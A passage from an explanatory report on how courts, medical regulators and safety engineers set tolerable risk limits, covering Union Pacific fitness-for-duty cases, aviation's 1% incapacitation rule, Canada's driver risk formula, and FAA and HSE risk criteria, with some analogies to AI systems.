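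One fixed probability cannot suit every job, because the two possible errors must be weighed against each other, as with AI systems. If an accident would be twice as bad as ending the worker's career, exclusion does less harm on average only when the probability of an accident is above 50%. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, the probability need only be above 0.1%. Judges don't put a number on a lost career, and a law against discrimination may well give it more weight than it has in this calculation. But under any reasonable weighting, the acceptable probability falls as the harm grows.

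The guidance also rules out "speculative or remote" risks. A risk is remote if it is unlikely, and speculative if there is little evidence for it. A risk of 0.1% a year, measured in 50,000 patients, is only remote, while a doctor's hunch that a patient has a 30% chance of collapsing is only speculative. Severe harm is a good reason to take a remote but measured risk seriously. It is a much weaker reason to accept a speculative one, because an employer can imagine a catastrophe in almost any job.

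### Union Pacific's limit of 1% a year

Union Pacific, a large US railroad, has defended one numerical limit in many lawsuits. It considers workers unfit for safety-critical jobs if their risk of sudden incapacitation is above 1% a year. (Medical regulators derive limits of this kind by working back from an accident rate they are willing to accept.)

Ross Christensen had worked for the railroad as a conductor for more than ten years when he had a stroke at home in January 2015. Judge Shepherd (2026) writes in *Christensen v. Union Pacific Railroad Co* that most of his neurological symptoms disappeared within four days. His neurologist cleared him to return to work by the end of February, and his cardiologist cleared him in early March. At the end of April, another specialist corrected the irregular heartbeat that had made him prone to strokes.

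Two Union Pacific doctors reviewed his records, and one of them barred him for a year from operating company vehicles and from working on or near moving trains, so he could not work as a conductor. By the time he applied to return, he had had no more strokes and no seizures. Another specialist described his recovery as excellent and judged him neurologically able to drive commercially.

In March 2016 the railroad extended the restrictions to five years. Its doctor, John Holland, explained that a stroke or bleed in the outer part of the brain, both of which Christensen had had, can damage tissue and cause seizures later, even in someone who has never had one. According to Holland, the risk falls below 1% a year only after five years without a seizure or anti-seizure drugs. He relied partly on guidance from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates commercial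 lorry and bus drivers, and reasoned that a conductor's job carries similar risks. Christensen unsuccessfully asked the railroad to reconsider in 2018 and never worked as a conductor again.

He sued in 2023. The trial judge ruled for Union Pacific without a trial, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed that decision on 11 August 2026. Christensen had made three arguments on appeal:

- **The assessment was not individual**, because the railroad applied a general five-year guideline. The court answered that its doctors had to study his records to find out whether the guideline applied to him.
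- **The decision was unreasonable**, because his own doctors had cleared him. The court held that the railroad's judgement had to be objectively reasonable, not correct. A jury might find that the railroad had been overcautious or wrong, but a disagreement between doctors does not make one side unreasonable. His neurologist had also conceded that no tool predicts this risk perfectly.
- **The evidence was out of date**, because the FMCSA had withdrawn its guidance, saying that some of it was obsolete or prescriptive. The court followed an earlier case in which the worker had not identified any medical literature that the railroad had missed, and held that Christensen had not shown a real dispute about the evidence either.

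The first answer is persuasive, since any estimate of one person's risk has to come from records of similar people. The third is weaker, because an employer is supposed to use current medical knowledge, and guidance that its own publisher has withdrawn as partly obsolete is doubtful evidence of that. In practice, Christensen had to find better evidence, although the employer had the burden of proof. Shepherd replies that in a ruling without a trial, once the employer has presented its evidence, the worker must show that there is something for a jury to decide.

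Under the second answer, an employer in the Eighth Circuit has to prove only that it had reasonable grounds to think the worker was dangerous, not that the worker was. This gives employers a lot of room to be cautious. The opinion contains no figure for Christensen's own yearly risk in 2016, and the judges did not consider why the limit should be 1% instead of 0.5% or 2%. The trial judge had accepted that the chance of a seizure might be relatively low, but called the potential harm extreme and the threat imminent by nature. If every sudden event counts as imminent, imminence does little to distinguish urgent risks from distant ones.

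### When the employer's evidence fails

Allan Sanders, a Union Pacific foreman who oversaw train repairs, had a brief cardiac arrest caused by a bleeding ulcer and recovered fully. Judge Colloton (2024) recounts in *Sanders v. Union Pacific Railroad Co* that the railroad told Sanders to take a treadmill test of his heart and fitness. He stopped early because his arthritic knees hurt, and asked to use an exercise bicycle instead. The railroad refused, concluded from the treadmill result that he was unfit for strenuous work, and kept him out of his job. According to the EEOC's *Brief for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae*, the company doctor never examined him in person.

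A jury awarded Sanders just over $1 million, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the verdict. The railroad had used a heart test that he couldn't complete because of his knees. His medical expert called the railroad's decision "completely wrong" and said it had no basis in medical principles. The railroad also failed to accommodate him when it refused to let him use a bicycle for the test, because the duty to accommodate covers tests as well as the work itself.

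Shepherd gives two reasons why Christensen lost and Sanders won. Christensen had no expert who said the railroad's decision was medically baseless, and Sanders's job was less critical to safety. He also distinguishes *EEOC v. Drivers Management* (2025), in which a trucking company turned away a deaf driver.

 The company's inquiries there amounted to "a few general calls", whereas Union Pacific's doctors had reviewed Christensen's medical records several times.

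Other tests used by employers have had more basic flaws. Ehemann describes a colour-vision test that Union Pacific gave to engineers who had failed an initial screening. Early versions failed 26.5% of people with normal colour vision. Mark Walker lost his job as an engineer after failing one, and the railroad settled his case in January 2025.

Ehemann argues that courts defer too readily to employers' doctors and should give more weight to the doctor who treats the worker. A treating doctor usually knows the patient better and does not work for the company, but may know little about the job. In another Union Pacific case before the Fifth Circuit, a nurse practitioner cleared a man with a traumatic brain injury to return to work without knowing what his duties were. Fitness depends on both the person and the role, so courts should not automatically defer to either doctor.

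### Averages and individuals

Mark Granas had been a Union Pacific trainman for sixteen years when he fell off a haystack on his farm and dislocated his shoulder. His surgeon and physical therapist both cleared him. The railroad permanently restricted him anyway, because its doctors believed that anyone with this injury had more than a 1% chance each year of dislocating the shoulder again. According to the EEOC, the doctors neither examined him nor tested what he could do. He went on to work in construction, climbing ladders to three-storey roofs and carrying 100-pound bags of cement. An expert for Granas put Granas's risk at "way less than 1 percent" and knew of no medical research that supported the railroad's rule.

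The jury found for Granas, and Union Pacific appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its brief, the EEOC asks the court to uphold the verdict. It argues that the railroad had no evidence that a serious accident was likely even if the shoulder dislocated again.

An average can hide large differences between the people in a group. Suppose that 1,000 workers have had the same injury, and that the yearly risk is 0.5% for 900 of them and 10% for the other 100. The average is 1.45%, so a 1% limit applied to the average excludes all 1,000, although 900 are well below the limit. If an examination can identify the 100, the employer should use it. If no examination can, 1.45% is the best available estimate for each worker, and the employer has to either exclude the 900 low-risk workers or admit the 100 high-risk ones.

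In *Harris v. Union Pacific* (2020), a trial judge allowed workers to challenge the 1% policy as a group, but the Eighth Circuit reversed that decision. According to Midpage's (2020) summary, the case involved more than 650 positions and many medical conditions, which a court would have to consider separately. The Eighth Circuit did not decide whether the policy was lawful, and workers have since had to bring individual cases, with different results.

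### Rules that apply to everyone

An employer can also set a general safety standard in advance, such as an eyesight requirement for bus drivers. If the standard tends to screen out people with disabilities, the employer can defend it as a "business necessity", but must show that it is related to the job and necessary to the business, and that no reasonable accommodation would let the excluded person do the work.

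After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, there was concern that a ship's officer's alcoholism had contributed to the accident. Exxon then permanently barred anyone who had ever been treated for substance abuse from about 10% of its jobs, in which mistakes were dangerous and supervision was light. The EEOC sued, arguing that Exxon had to show that each employee it demoted under the rule was a direct threat. It said that some of them had finished treatment decades earlier.

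The Fifth Circuit disagreed. Higginbotham held that the direct-threat test applies when an employer reacts to one person's supposed risk, while a rule for everyone in a type of job can be defended as a business necessity. The court sent the case back without approving Exxon's rule, with instructions to consider both how often people relapse and how bad an accident could be. A small probability counts for more when the possible harm is large, although Higginbotham's description of the probability as "discounted by the magnitude of its consequences" suggests the opposite.

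The worry is that an employer could avoid assessing anyone by writing its prejudice into a general rule. Higginbotham replies that business necessity needs a different kind of proof but is no easier to meet. The EEOC takes the stricter position that an employer who applies a general safety rule to a person with a disability should have to meet the direct-threat standard. In Granas's case, the jury also rejected the railroad's business-necessity defence.

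Age discrimination law is clearer about when a group rule is fair. In 1976 the Fifth Circuit considered the case of Tamiami Trail Tours, a Florida bus company that refused to hire drivers over 40. New drivers spent roughly their first ten years on call around the clock and might have to leave for another state at short notice. The company argued that older recruits could not do this safely.

The court applied a two-part test. First, the qualifications an employer demands must be reasonably necessary to the essence of its business, which for a bus company is carrying passengers safely. The more likely or severe an accident would be, the stricter the qualifications may be. Second, the employer must show either that substantially everyone in the excluded group would be unsafe, or that it has no practical way to tell the safe members from the unsafe ones.

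Tamiami relied on the second alternative. Statistics linking age to accidents were not enough, because a medical examination might detect the physical problems that caused the accidents. The company won because its medical expert testified that even the best examinations could not detect every change that makes an older driver less safe. The government's expert denied that age was related to safe driving at all. The trial judge believed the company's expert, and the appeals court would overturn that finding only if it was clearly wrong.

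The ruling therefore depended on what doctors could measure at the time, and a better examination would remove the justification for the rule. In a similar case against Greyhound, another appeals court had used a much looser standard. The company had to show only that hiring older drivers might endanger one more person, a test almost any exclusion could pass. By Greyhound's own figures, its safest drivers were aged about 50 to 56 and had 16 to 20 years' experience, so age alone was a poor guide to risk.

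### What the law leaves to judgement

None of these laws sets a maximum probability of harm that applies to every job. The 1% limit is Union Pacific's own. A jury rejected it in the case of a trainman with a shoulder problem, but the Eighth Circuit accepted a five-year restriction based on it for a conductor who had had a stroke. A single legal limit would be more predictable, but it would treat a clerk who has had a seizure the same as a conductor who has had one. The law instead specifies which factors an employer must consider and what counts as evidence, and most of the circuits that have decided the question require the employer to prove its case.

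Congress designed these rules mainly to protect workers. Ehemann notes that the 2024 unemployment rate for people with disabilities was nearly double that for other people. Requiring employers to justify an exclusion is meant to stop fear from keeping people with disabilities out of work. Software has no career to protect, so this reason for placing the burden on the employer may not apply to it.

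When an excluded worker sues, passengers, patients and fellow workers are not parties to the case, so they depend on the employer to raise the danger they face. The employer has reasons for caution, including the damages it might owe after an accident, but it may also have reasons to take too much risk, such as a shortage of staff. A worker it keeps on has no reason to sue. The direct-threat defence lets an employer exclude a dangerous worker but does not by itself require it to, so the public also needs rules that set a minimum standard of fitness.

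## How do medical regulators turn a safety target into a fitness limit?

Aviation and driver licensing authorities set minimum standards of this kind, often by limiting a person's yearly chance of sudden incapacitation. Union Pacific's 1% limit for railway workers has the same form. To derive such a limit, a regulator decides how much harm is tolerable, estimates how often an incapacitation would cause that harm, and works backwards to the highest chance of incapacitation allowed in the role.

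### The 1% rule for airline pilots

A cardiologist can estimate the chance that a pilot who has had a heart attack will have another within a year, but the estimate alone doesn't settle whether the pilot may fly. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level*, a presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), trace the usual answer to a 1973 paper. It linked the medical risk that doctors should accept to the risk that engineers already accepted in aircraft. A British workshop on aviation cardiology proposed the 1% rule in 1984. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets out the calculation in *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of its medical manual:

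1. Some countries aimed for no more than one fatal accident, from any cause, in 10 million flying hours. Several were already close to that rate.
2. They allotted a tenth of this risk to human failure, and a tenth of that to medical incapacitation. Illness may therefore cause one fatal accident in a billion hours.
3. ICAO assumes a one-hour flight in which only the first and last three minutes are critical. An incapacitation at a random moment has a 1 in 10 chance of falling within them.
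4. If a pilot collapses in those minutes, the second pilot fails to take over safely 1 time in 100.
5. Only 1 incapacitation in 1,000 (10 × 100) therefore ends in a fatal accident, so each pilot may have one incapacitation in a million hours.
6. A year has 8,760 hours, which ICAO rounds to 10,000. One in a million per hour is then about 1% a year.

The limit is 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 0.88% a year without the rounding in the last step.

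The last step uses every hour of the year because a pilot can fall ill at any time. A pilot at the limit who flies 800 hours a year has about a 1 in 1,100 chance each year of being incapacitated in flight. ICAO notes that the chance of an incapacitation doubles when two such pilots fly together, which would put the flight at twice the accident target. Few crews are likely to be in that position. Evans and Radcliffe (2012), in *The Annual Incapacitation Rate of Commercial Pilots*, counted 40 incapacitations, on and off duty, among 16,145 UK commercial pilots in 2004, or 0.25% a year. They regard this as a minimum.

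The figure for the second pilot comes from a simulator study that the medical director of a British airline reported in 1984. Crews on routine competency checks faced more than 1,300 simulated incapacitations at critical moments. About 800 of these involved no other major failure, and roughly 1 in 400 of those ended in a crash. ICAO uses 1 in 100 because crews in a simulator may be expecting something to go wrong. If there were two crashes in 800 trials, as the figures imply, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 110, with the lower result due to chance. The 1 in 100 is therefore less cautious than it looks, since it leaves little allowance for the difference between a simulator and a real cockpit.

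### Without a second pilot

None of the factor of 1,000 applies to a solo pilot. To meet the same accident target, a solo pilot's risk of incapacitation could be no more than one in a billion per hour, or about 0.001% a year. The UK pilots' average was 250 times that. ICAO therefore states that the 1% rule cannot apply to a pilot who flies alone in public transport.

Some countries apply the 1% limit to private pilots anyway, including those who fly alone. If every incapacitation of a solo pilot is fatal, the same limit allows illness to cause one fatal accident in a million hours, 1,000 times the airline target. ICAO considers this reasonable because people demand less safety from private flying.

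The calculation also relies on the second pilot in cruise, where it treats an incapacitation as harmless. ALPA (2025), an airline pilots' union, opposes plans to reduce the number of pilots on the flight deck and argues that current technology cannot reliably detect when a pilot becomes incapacitated. The union has an interest in keeping pilots employed, but the calculation is sensitive to whether an incapacitation is noticed. Suppose 1 in 100 incapacitations in cruise also ended in a fatal accident because nobody noticed in time. Then 1 in 100 incapacitations would be fatal overall, instead of 1 in 1,000, and the limit would fall from 1% to 0.1% a year.

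The factor of 1,000 also depends on the two pilots not falling ill together. In surveys of airline pilots in 1968 and 1988, stomach and bowel trouble made up 75% of the incapacitations they reported. Two pilots who eat the same contaminated meal may both be ill an hour later. ICAO recommends separate meals to prevent this kind of common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason.

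Crews also need a way to notice a colleague who is upright but no longer functioning. Under the "two communication" rule, a pilot should suspect incapacitation if a colleague twice fails to respond properly when spoken to. One such failure is enough if there is also a significant deviation from the planned flight profile or standard procedure.

### The Canadian formula for drivers

Canadian cardiologists had a similar problem with patients who wanted to drive again. In the 1990s a task force led by Jim Brennan devised a formula, which the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's *Assessment of the Cardiac Patient for Fitness to Drive and Fly* (2003) explains and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *The Canadian Risk of Harm Formula* reproduces for British readers:

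risk of harm = time driving × vehicle factor × yearly chance of sudden incapacitation × chance that an incapacitation causes a fatal or injury-producing accident

Harm here means death or injury to anyone other than the driver. The task force assumed that a commercial driver spends 25% of the year at the wheel and a private driver 4%. Someone else was hurt or killed in fewer than 2% of reported cases in which a driver died suddenly or lost consciousness, so the task force used 0.02 for all drivers. Truckers were involved in about 2% of road accidents but 7.2% of fatal ones, so it gave a heavy truck a vehicle factor of 1 and a car 0.28 (2 ÷ 7.2).

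The task force still needed a tolerable level of harm. Canada had no published standard, so it inferred one from existing practice. Guidelines already allowed truck drivers to return to work three months after a heart attack if they did well on an exercise test and had no disqualifying heart rhythm. The available data put such a driver's chance of dying from heart disease within a year at 1% or more. Not all of those deaths would be sudden, but fainting and strokes would at least partly make up the difference, so the task force set the chance of sudden incapacitation at 1%:

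0.25 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 a year

It then applied the same risk of harm to a private driver and solved for the chance of incapacitation:

0.00005 ÷ (0.04 × 0.28 × 0.02) = 0.223, or about 22% a year

| | Heavy-truck driver | Private driver |
|---|---|---|
| Time driving | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Vehicle factor | 1 | 0.28 |
| Chance that an incapacitation causes a fatal or injury-producing accident | 0.02 | 0.02 |
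| Permitted yearly chance of incapacitation | 1% | 22% |
| Yearly risk of harm to others | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Someone with a more than one in five chance of collapsing within a year can be allowed to drive because most of those collapses would happen away from the car, and few of the rest would hurt anyone else.

The formula produced only the 22% limit for private drivers. The 1% limit for truck drivers was an input, taken from what Canada already allowed. The chance that an incapacitation causes a serious accident cancels when the two drivers are compared, so an error in it does not affect the 22%, though it does affect how much harm Canada is accepting. If the true chance were 6% instead of 2%, the private limit would still be 22%, but each driver would pose a yearly risk of 1 in 6,700.

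The other inputs are averages, and some drivers are far from them. A taxi driver spends as much time on the road as a trucker but in a lighter vehicle, so the formula would set a limit of about 3.6%. But the society classes anyone who drives for a living as a commercial driver, so the taxi driver gets the 1% limit. A private driver may spend up to 720 hours a year at the wheel, which is twice the average. At 720 hours, the formula would set a limit of about 11% instead of 22%.

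Doctors mostly see the result as a table of waiting periods. After a single unexplained faint, the 2003 report sets a wait of one week for private drivers and 12 months for commercial drivers. It normally disqualifies commercial drivers with an implanted defibrillator, but allows those whose yearly risk is 1% or less to be considered individually.

### Solving backwards

A regulator can use the same method for any role in which it can estimate exposure and the effect of the safeguards:

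permitted failure rate = tolerable harm ÷ (exposure × chance that the safeguards miss a failure × average harm from a missed failure)

The hospital pharmacy's earlier limit of one wrong dose in 500,000 orders (for 100,000 orders a year, one death per 20 wrong doses and 0.01 tolerable deaths a year) assumed no recheck. If a pharmacist's recheck catches 80% of wrong doses, the AI system may make one in 100,000 orders:

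0.01 ÷ (100,000 × 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.00001

If the pharmacist comes to trust the system and catches only 40% of its errors, the limit tightens to one error in 300,000. A system that passed with one error in 100,000 is then unfit, even though its software has not changed. The pharmacist's catch rate therefore needs testing as much as the software does.

A limit derived for one role can't simply be applied to another. Aviation's 1% depends on having a trained colleague at a second set of controls, while Canada's 1% is based on a heavy truck and a particular history of letting heart patients drive. The two figures match largely by coincidence. A railroad that wants a limit for conductors would have to estimate how often a conductor's collapse injures someone and decide how much risk of such injury to accept.

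The Canadian limit also applies to each driver separately. If 10,000 drivers were at the limit, together they would cause about one accident that kills or injures someone every two years (10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5 a year). To limit the total, a regulator has to know how many people, or copies of a system, will be operating under the limit.

### Where the estimates are weak

Much of the data is old or indirect. The estimate for the second pilot still depends on the 1984 simulator study, although cockpits and crew training have changed since. TRB's *Pilot Medical Incapacitation Event Data Pathways for Safety Assurance* describes a project to improve reporting by US airlines, and notes that the FAA has no systematic approach to tracking pilot incapacitations. ICAO's data is incomplete because some countries don't send reports. The diagnosis also often comes from another crew member with no medical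 training.

The Canadian Cardiovascular Society often has to estimate a driver's risk of incapacitation from other events, such as sudden death, dangerous heart rhythms or defibrillator shocks. For drivers who have had a heart attack, it uses sudden cardiac death. Counting only deaths leaves out people who pass out and recover, and counting shocks includes some that wouldn't incapacitate the patient. Nobody has randomly assigned heart patients to drive or not, and the society acknowledges that its evidence doesn't measure their collision rates or the benefit of stopping them from driving.

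Even good data may not show which side of a limit a person is on. Suppose doctors followed 400 pilots with the same heart condition for a year and three were incapacitated. The estimated risk is 0.75%, which meets the 1% rule. But with only three events, the true risk could plausibly be between about 0.15% and 2.2%. A doctor who clears a pilot with this condition and records only the 0.75% estimate makes the decision look more certain than it is.

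Both calculations deal with sudden incapacitation, but pilots also become unfit in other ways. ICAO describes a captain who twice descended 400 or 500 feet below his assigned altitude and reacted slowly when his colleague warned him. It's harder to take over from a captain who is conscious and perhaps obstinate than from one who has collapsed, so the 1 in 100 figure may be far too optimistic for such cases. ICAO also reports that training pilots to recognise incapacitation seems less effective when the cause is mental. Evans (2009), the head of ICAO's medical section, concedes in the presentation *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* that many illnesses, especially psychiatric ones, are not suited to numerical analysis. Fatigue and stress vary from day to day, so pilots check themselves for both with a short checklist before a flight. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development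 in aviation* describes this check as a second line of defence after medical examinations.

The starting targets are also open to challenge. Neither of aviation's two one-tenth shares was measured. If a regulator allotted medical incapacitation a fifth of human failure instead of a tenth, the 1% rule would become a 2% rule. The Canadian target treats whatever the country allowed in the past as acceptable, but doctors may have let truck drivers return after three months because they had never worked out the danger.

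A stricter limit may not improve safety. ICAO warns that grounding older pilots with minor health problems could harm safety if less experienced pilots replace them, though it has little data on how experience affects accidents. Pilots who think the rules are unjust may also hide their symptoms from the examiner, who usually learns more from a pilot's account of their health than from the examination.

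### Revising the limits

Greenhaw and Tvaryanas broke the 1% rule into eight statements and checked each against newer data or FAA practice. They found that a typical flight now lasts two hours instead of one, and that the critical period is 3% of the flight instead of 10%. They could not settle how often the second pilot fails, so they calculated the accident rate with three values. The last column below shows the limit, calculated from their results, that would just meet the original target of one fatal accident in a billion hours.

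| Second pilot fails to take over | Fatal accidents per billion hours under a 1% limit | Limit that meets the original target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 0.35 | 2.8% a year |
| 1 time in 200 | 0.18 | 5.7% a year |
| 1 time in 400 | 0.09 | 11.4% a year |

On these figures, the 1% rule is about 3 to 11 times stricter than its target requires. That is some reason to relax it, but the higher limits still depend on the assumption that incapacitation in cruise is harmless, which Greenhaw and Tvaryanas list among the weakest assumptions. They suggest repeating the simulator study with the airlines. That would be sensible before adopting a limit of 5% or more, because the choice between 1 in 100 and 1 in 400 changes the calculated limit fourfold. Canada's aviation regulator already accepts 2% a year, and 5% for a pilot who flies with a certified safety copilot. As of 2023, the FAA had not used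 the 1% rule.

Air forces have moved towards risk matrices, grids with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A matrix can treat a mild, recurring problem differently from a sudden collapse. Suppose a pilot has a 3% chance each year of another brief episode of irregular heartbeat, uncomfortable but not disabling. A doctor who applied the 1% rule to any recurrence would ground the pilot, but a matrix could allow the pilot to fly because the likely harm is small. An air force can also use a stricter matrix for a fighter pilot, who flies alone, than for a transport pilot.

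Mayes, Keirns and Hicks compared a US Air Force matrix with decisions that doctors had already made with the 1% rule in mind. The two agreed in 88 of 99 cases. The matrix was more lenient in eight and stricter in three, two of which came from a mistaken omission in the original decision. This shows that switching to the matrix would make a modest difference, but the comparison doesn't establish that either method predicts incapacitation correctly. A matrix also doesn't show uncertainty, so the pilot with an estimated risk of 0.75% would appear in one cell even when the data are consistent with several.

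The core of Canadian driving guidance has changed less. In its 2023 update, the Canadian Cardiovascular Society revised its risk estimates for patients on modern treatment but kept the formula and both limits. The society calls the 1 in 20,000 benchmark arbitrary, but defends it because it treats people with different heart conditions consistently and because the society knows of no other numerical estimate of what the public will tolerate. The benchmark can also make the rules more lenient. For people who faint because of a common reflex, even repeatedly, the society found the risk of fainting at the wheel so low that driving restrictions are unnecessary. In 2003 it had told private drivers with repeated faints of this kind to wait a week before driving, and commercial drivers to wait a year.

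Licensing authorities also consider more than the diagnosis. CCMTA's *National Safety Code Standard 6* (2021), which sets medical standards for drivers across Canada, emphasises how well a person can drive, partly because Canadian courts require authorities to assess each driver individually. An authority can take into account whether a driver compensates for an impairment, and can attach conditions to a licence.

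The best reply to the critics is that an explicit estimate can be corrected. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas identified the length of the critical period as out of date and calculated the effect of changing it. They could not have done this if a panel of senior doctors had simply judged a pilot unfit. Evans credits a numerical target with reducing the influence of "eminent opinion" and making decisions more consistent. But somebody has to collect the data and make the correction. The Canadian benchmark has not changed since 1996. Its long use is evidence that doctors and licensing authorities find it acceptable, but not that the true risk is 1 in 20,000.

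## What failure rates do safety engineers accept, and why?

Safety engineers accept fairly frequent failures if they do little harm, but almost none if they could kill many people. In an airliner, they accept a failure that slightly adds to the crew's work about once in 1,000 flight hours, but one that would probably destroy the aircraft only once in a billion flight hours. Aviation doctors took their accident target from these engineers, and both groups work backwards from a tolerable amount of harm.

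### Severity classes in aviation

The FAA sorts aircraft system failures by how bad their effects would be, and limits the average probability of each class. The classes below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for airliner manufacturers.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
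| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one accident in 10 million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

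10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The figure of 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft was a working assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000, each exactly as likely as the limit allows, its systems would cause one severe accident per million hours, the same rate regulators had attributed to all causes combined. The FAA keeps the limit because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable safety record, and adds that the limit is not a target for the accident rate.

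To see how strict the limit is, suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure that occurs at the maximum allowed rate would have about a 9% chance of happening even once in those 90 million hours.

Besides meeting the numerical limit, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe before the FAA will approve it, so designers add backups. For example, if a catastrophe requires both a component and its backup to fail, and the backup is broken and unnoticed a thousandth of the time, the main component can fail once in a million hours and still meet the limit, since 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. But this multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. If 1 in 100 of the main component's failures comes from a fire that also destroys the backup, the pair fails about 11 times as often as the limit allows.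 The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to study common-cause failures separately.

These numbers do not include crew errors because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify them. A manufacturer can assume the crew will respond correctly if specialists agree that the warning is recognisable and the workload is reasonable.

### Tolerable risk in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) starts from the risk to each person instead of the failure rate of each system. Its approach grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 the head of that inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk for workers and the public. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends the idea from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general, and divides a person's yearly risk of death into three regions:

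- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk.
- **Tolerable:** between those limits and 1 in a million, provided that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million, where HSE does not usually ask for more.

HSE justifies the lowest figure by comparing it with the risks of everyday life. People's risk of dying is about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and they readily use electricity, which carries a risk of around 1 in a million. The upper limits reflect international agreements about the activities that are hardest to control, and risks in most industries are far below these limits. In 1999/2000, the death rate was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 389,000 for service workers.

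Since few employers come near the upper limits, the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable matters more in practice. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than the negligence formula. Suppose 40 workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000, or 0.002 expected deaths a year in total, and a machine guard would halve that risk. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £2,000 a year. The negligence formula would not require an employer to pay £5,000 a year for it. But if an inspector considers a cost grossly disproportionate only above three times the benefit, the employer must pay up to £6,000 a year.

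HSE describes the upper limit as mainly a matter of equity and the rules below it as mainly a matter of utility. However useful a factory is, it may not expose a few workers to an extreme risk. Below the limit, the employer can weigh costs against safety. The limits apply to the total risk from all the hazards a person faces at work, so a single machine or AI system can account for only part of the permitted risk.

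### Nuclear goals and railway comparisons

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals tied to the risks people already face. A person living near a nuclear plant should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no higher than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. A similar goal covers cancer. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, roughly the US figure at the time, the goal is a risk of no more than 1 in 2 million a year. This is 200 times stricter than HSE's limit for the public, but HSE expects employers to stay well below its limit, whereas the American figure is a goal. The American goal would also become looser if car crashes killed more people, even though nuclear plants were no safer.

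Nuclear engineers estimate such small risks with probabilistic risk assessment. They draw a fault tree, which works back from an accident to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, or an event tree, which follows what happens after one failure as each safeguard works or fails. They then put a probability on each step and combine the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of these trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

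European railways can sometimes avoid estimating an absolute risk. The French rule described earlier requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, and EU rules also let a railway use a similar system as a reference. An existing line has an accident record, so comparing a new system with it is easier than calculating the risk from scratch. The rule also stops safety from getting worse. But if a new signalling system is ten times safer than the old one and becomes the next reference, the requirement tightens tenfold without anyone deciding that the extra safety is worth its cost.

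### Does one accident that kills 100 count for more?

Limits on individual risk can miss a possible disaster. Suppose 10,000 people live around a chemical plant and each has a 1 in a million chance each year of being killed by it. Each resident's risk is at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, yet the plant may have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 100 of them.

Engineers show this with frequency–fatality (FN) curves, which plot a number of deaths, N, along the bottom and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people up the side. HSE's limit for a major industrial site, 50 or more deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, is one point on such a graph. It comes from the risk at the Canvey Island installations on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

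To extend the limit to other numbers of deaths, a regulator has to decide how steeply the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. The table shows two possible limits that both pass through HSE's point.

| Deaths | Frequency falls in proportion to deaths | Frequency falls with the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 200 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
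| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

A regulator who uses the middle column considers one accident that kills 100 people as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each. One who uses the right-hand column considers it as bad as 10,000 single-death accidents. Dutch planners have used the right-hand column's steeper slope for hazardous plants.

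One argument for giving large accidents extra weight is that they overwhelm hospitals, empty towns and destroy trust in an industry. The objection, as in the earlier comparison of the pharmacy and the chemical plant, is that every death should count equally. HSE takes the wider effects of large accidents into account, but it says there are no generally agreed weights even for simpler comparisons, such as a child's death with an elderly person's.

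It seems better to estimate the wider damage directly and add it to the severity than to square the number of deaths. Squaring implies that 100 deaths together are as bad as 10,000 apart, which few people would defend. Aviation regulators largely avoid the question, since the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is the same whether it kills two people or 300. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid outside major industrial sites, for example for a burst dam or a stadium crush, so an AI regulator would need a separate argument for adopting it.

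### Safety integrity levels

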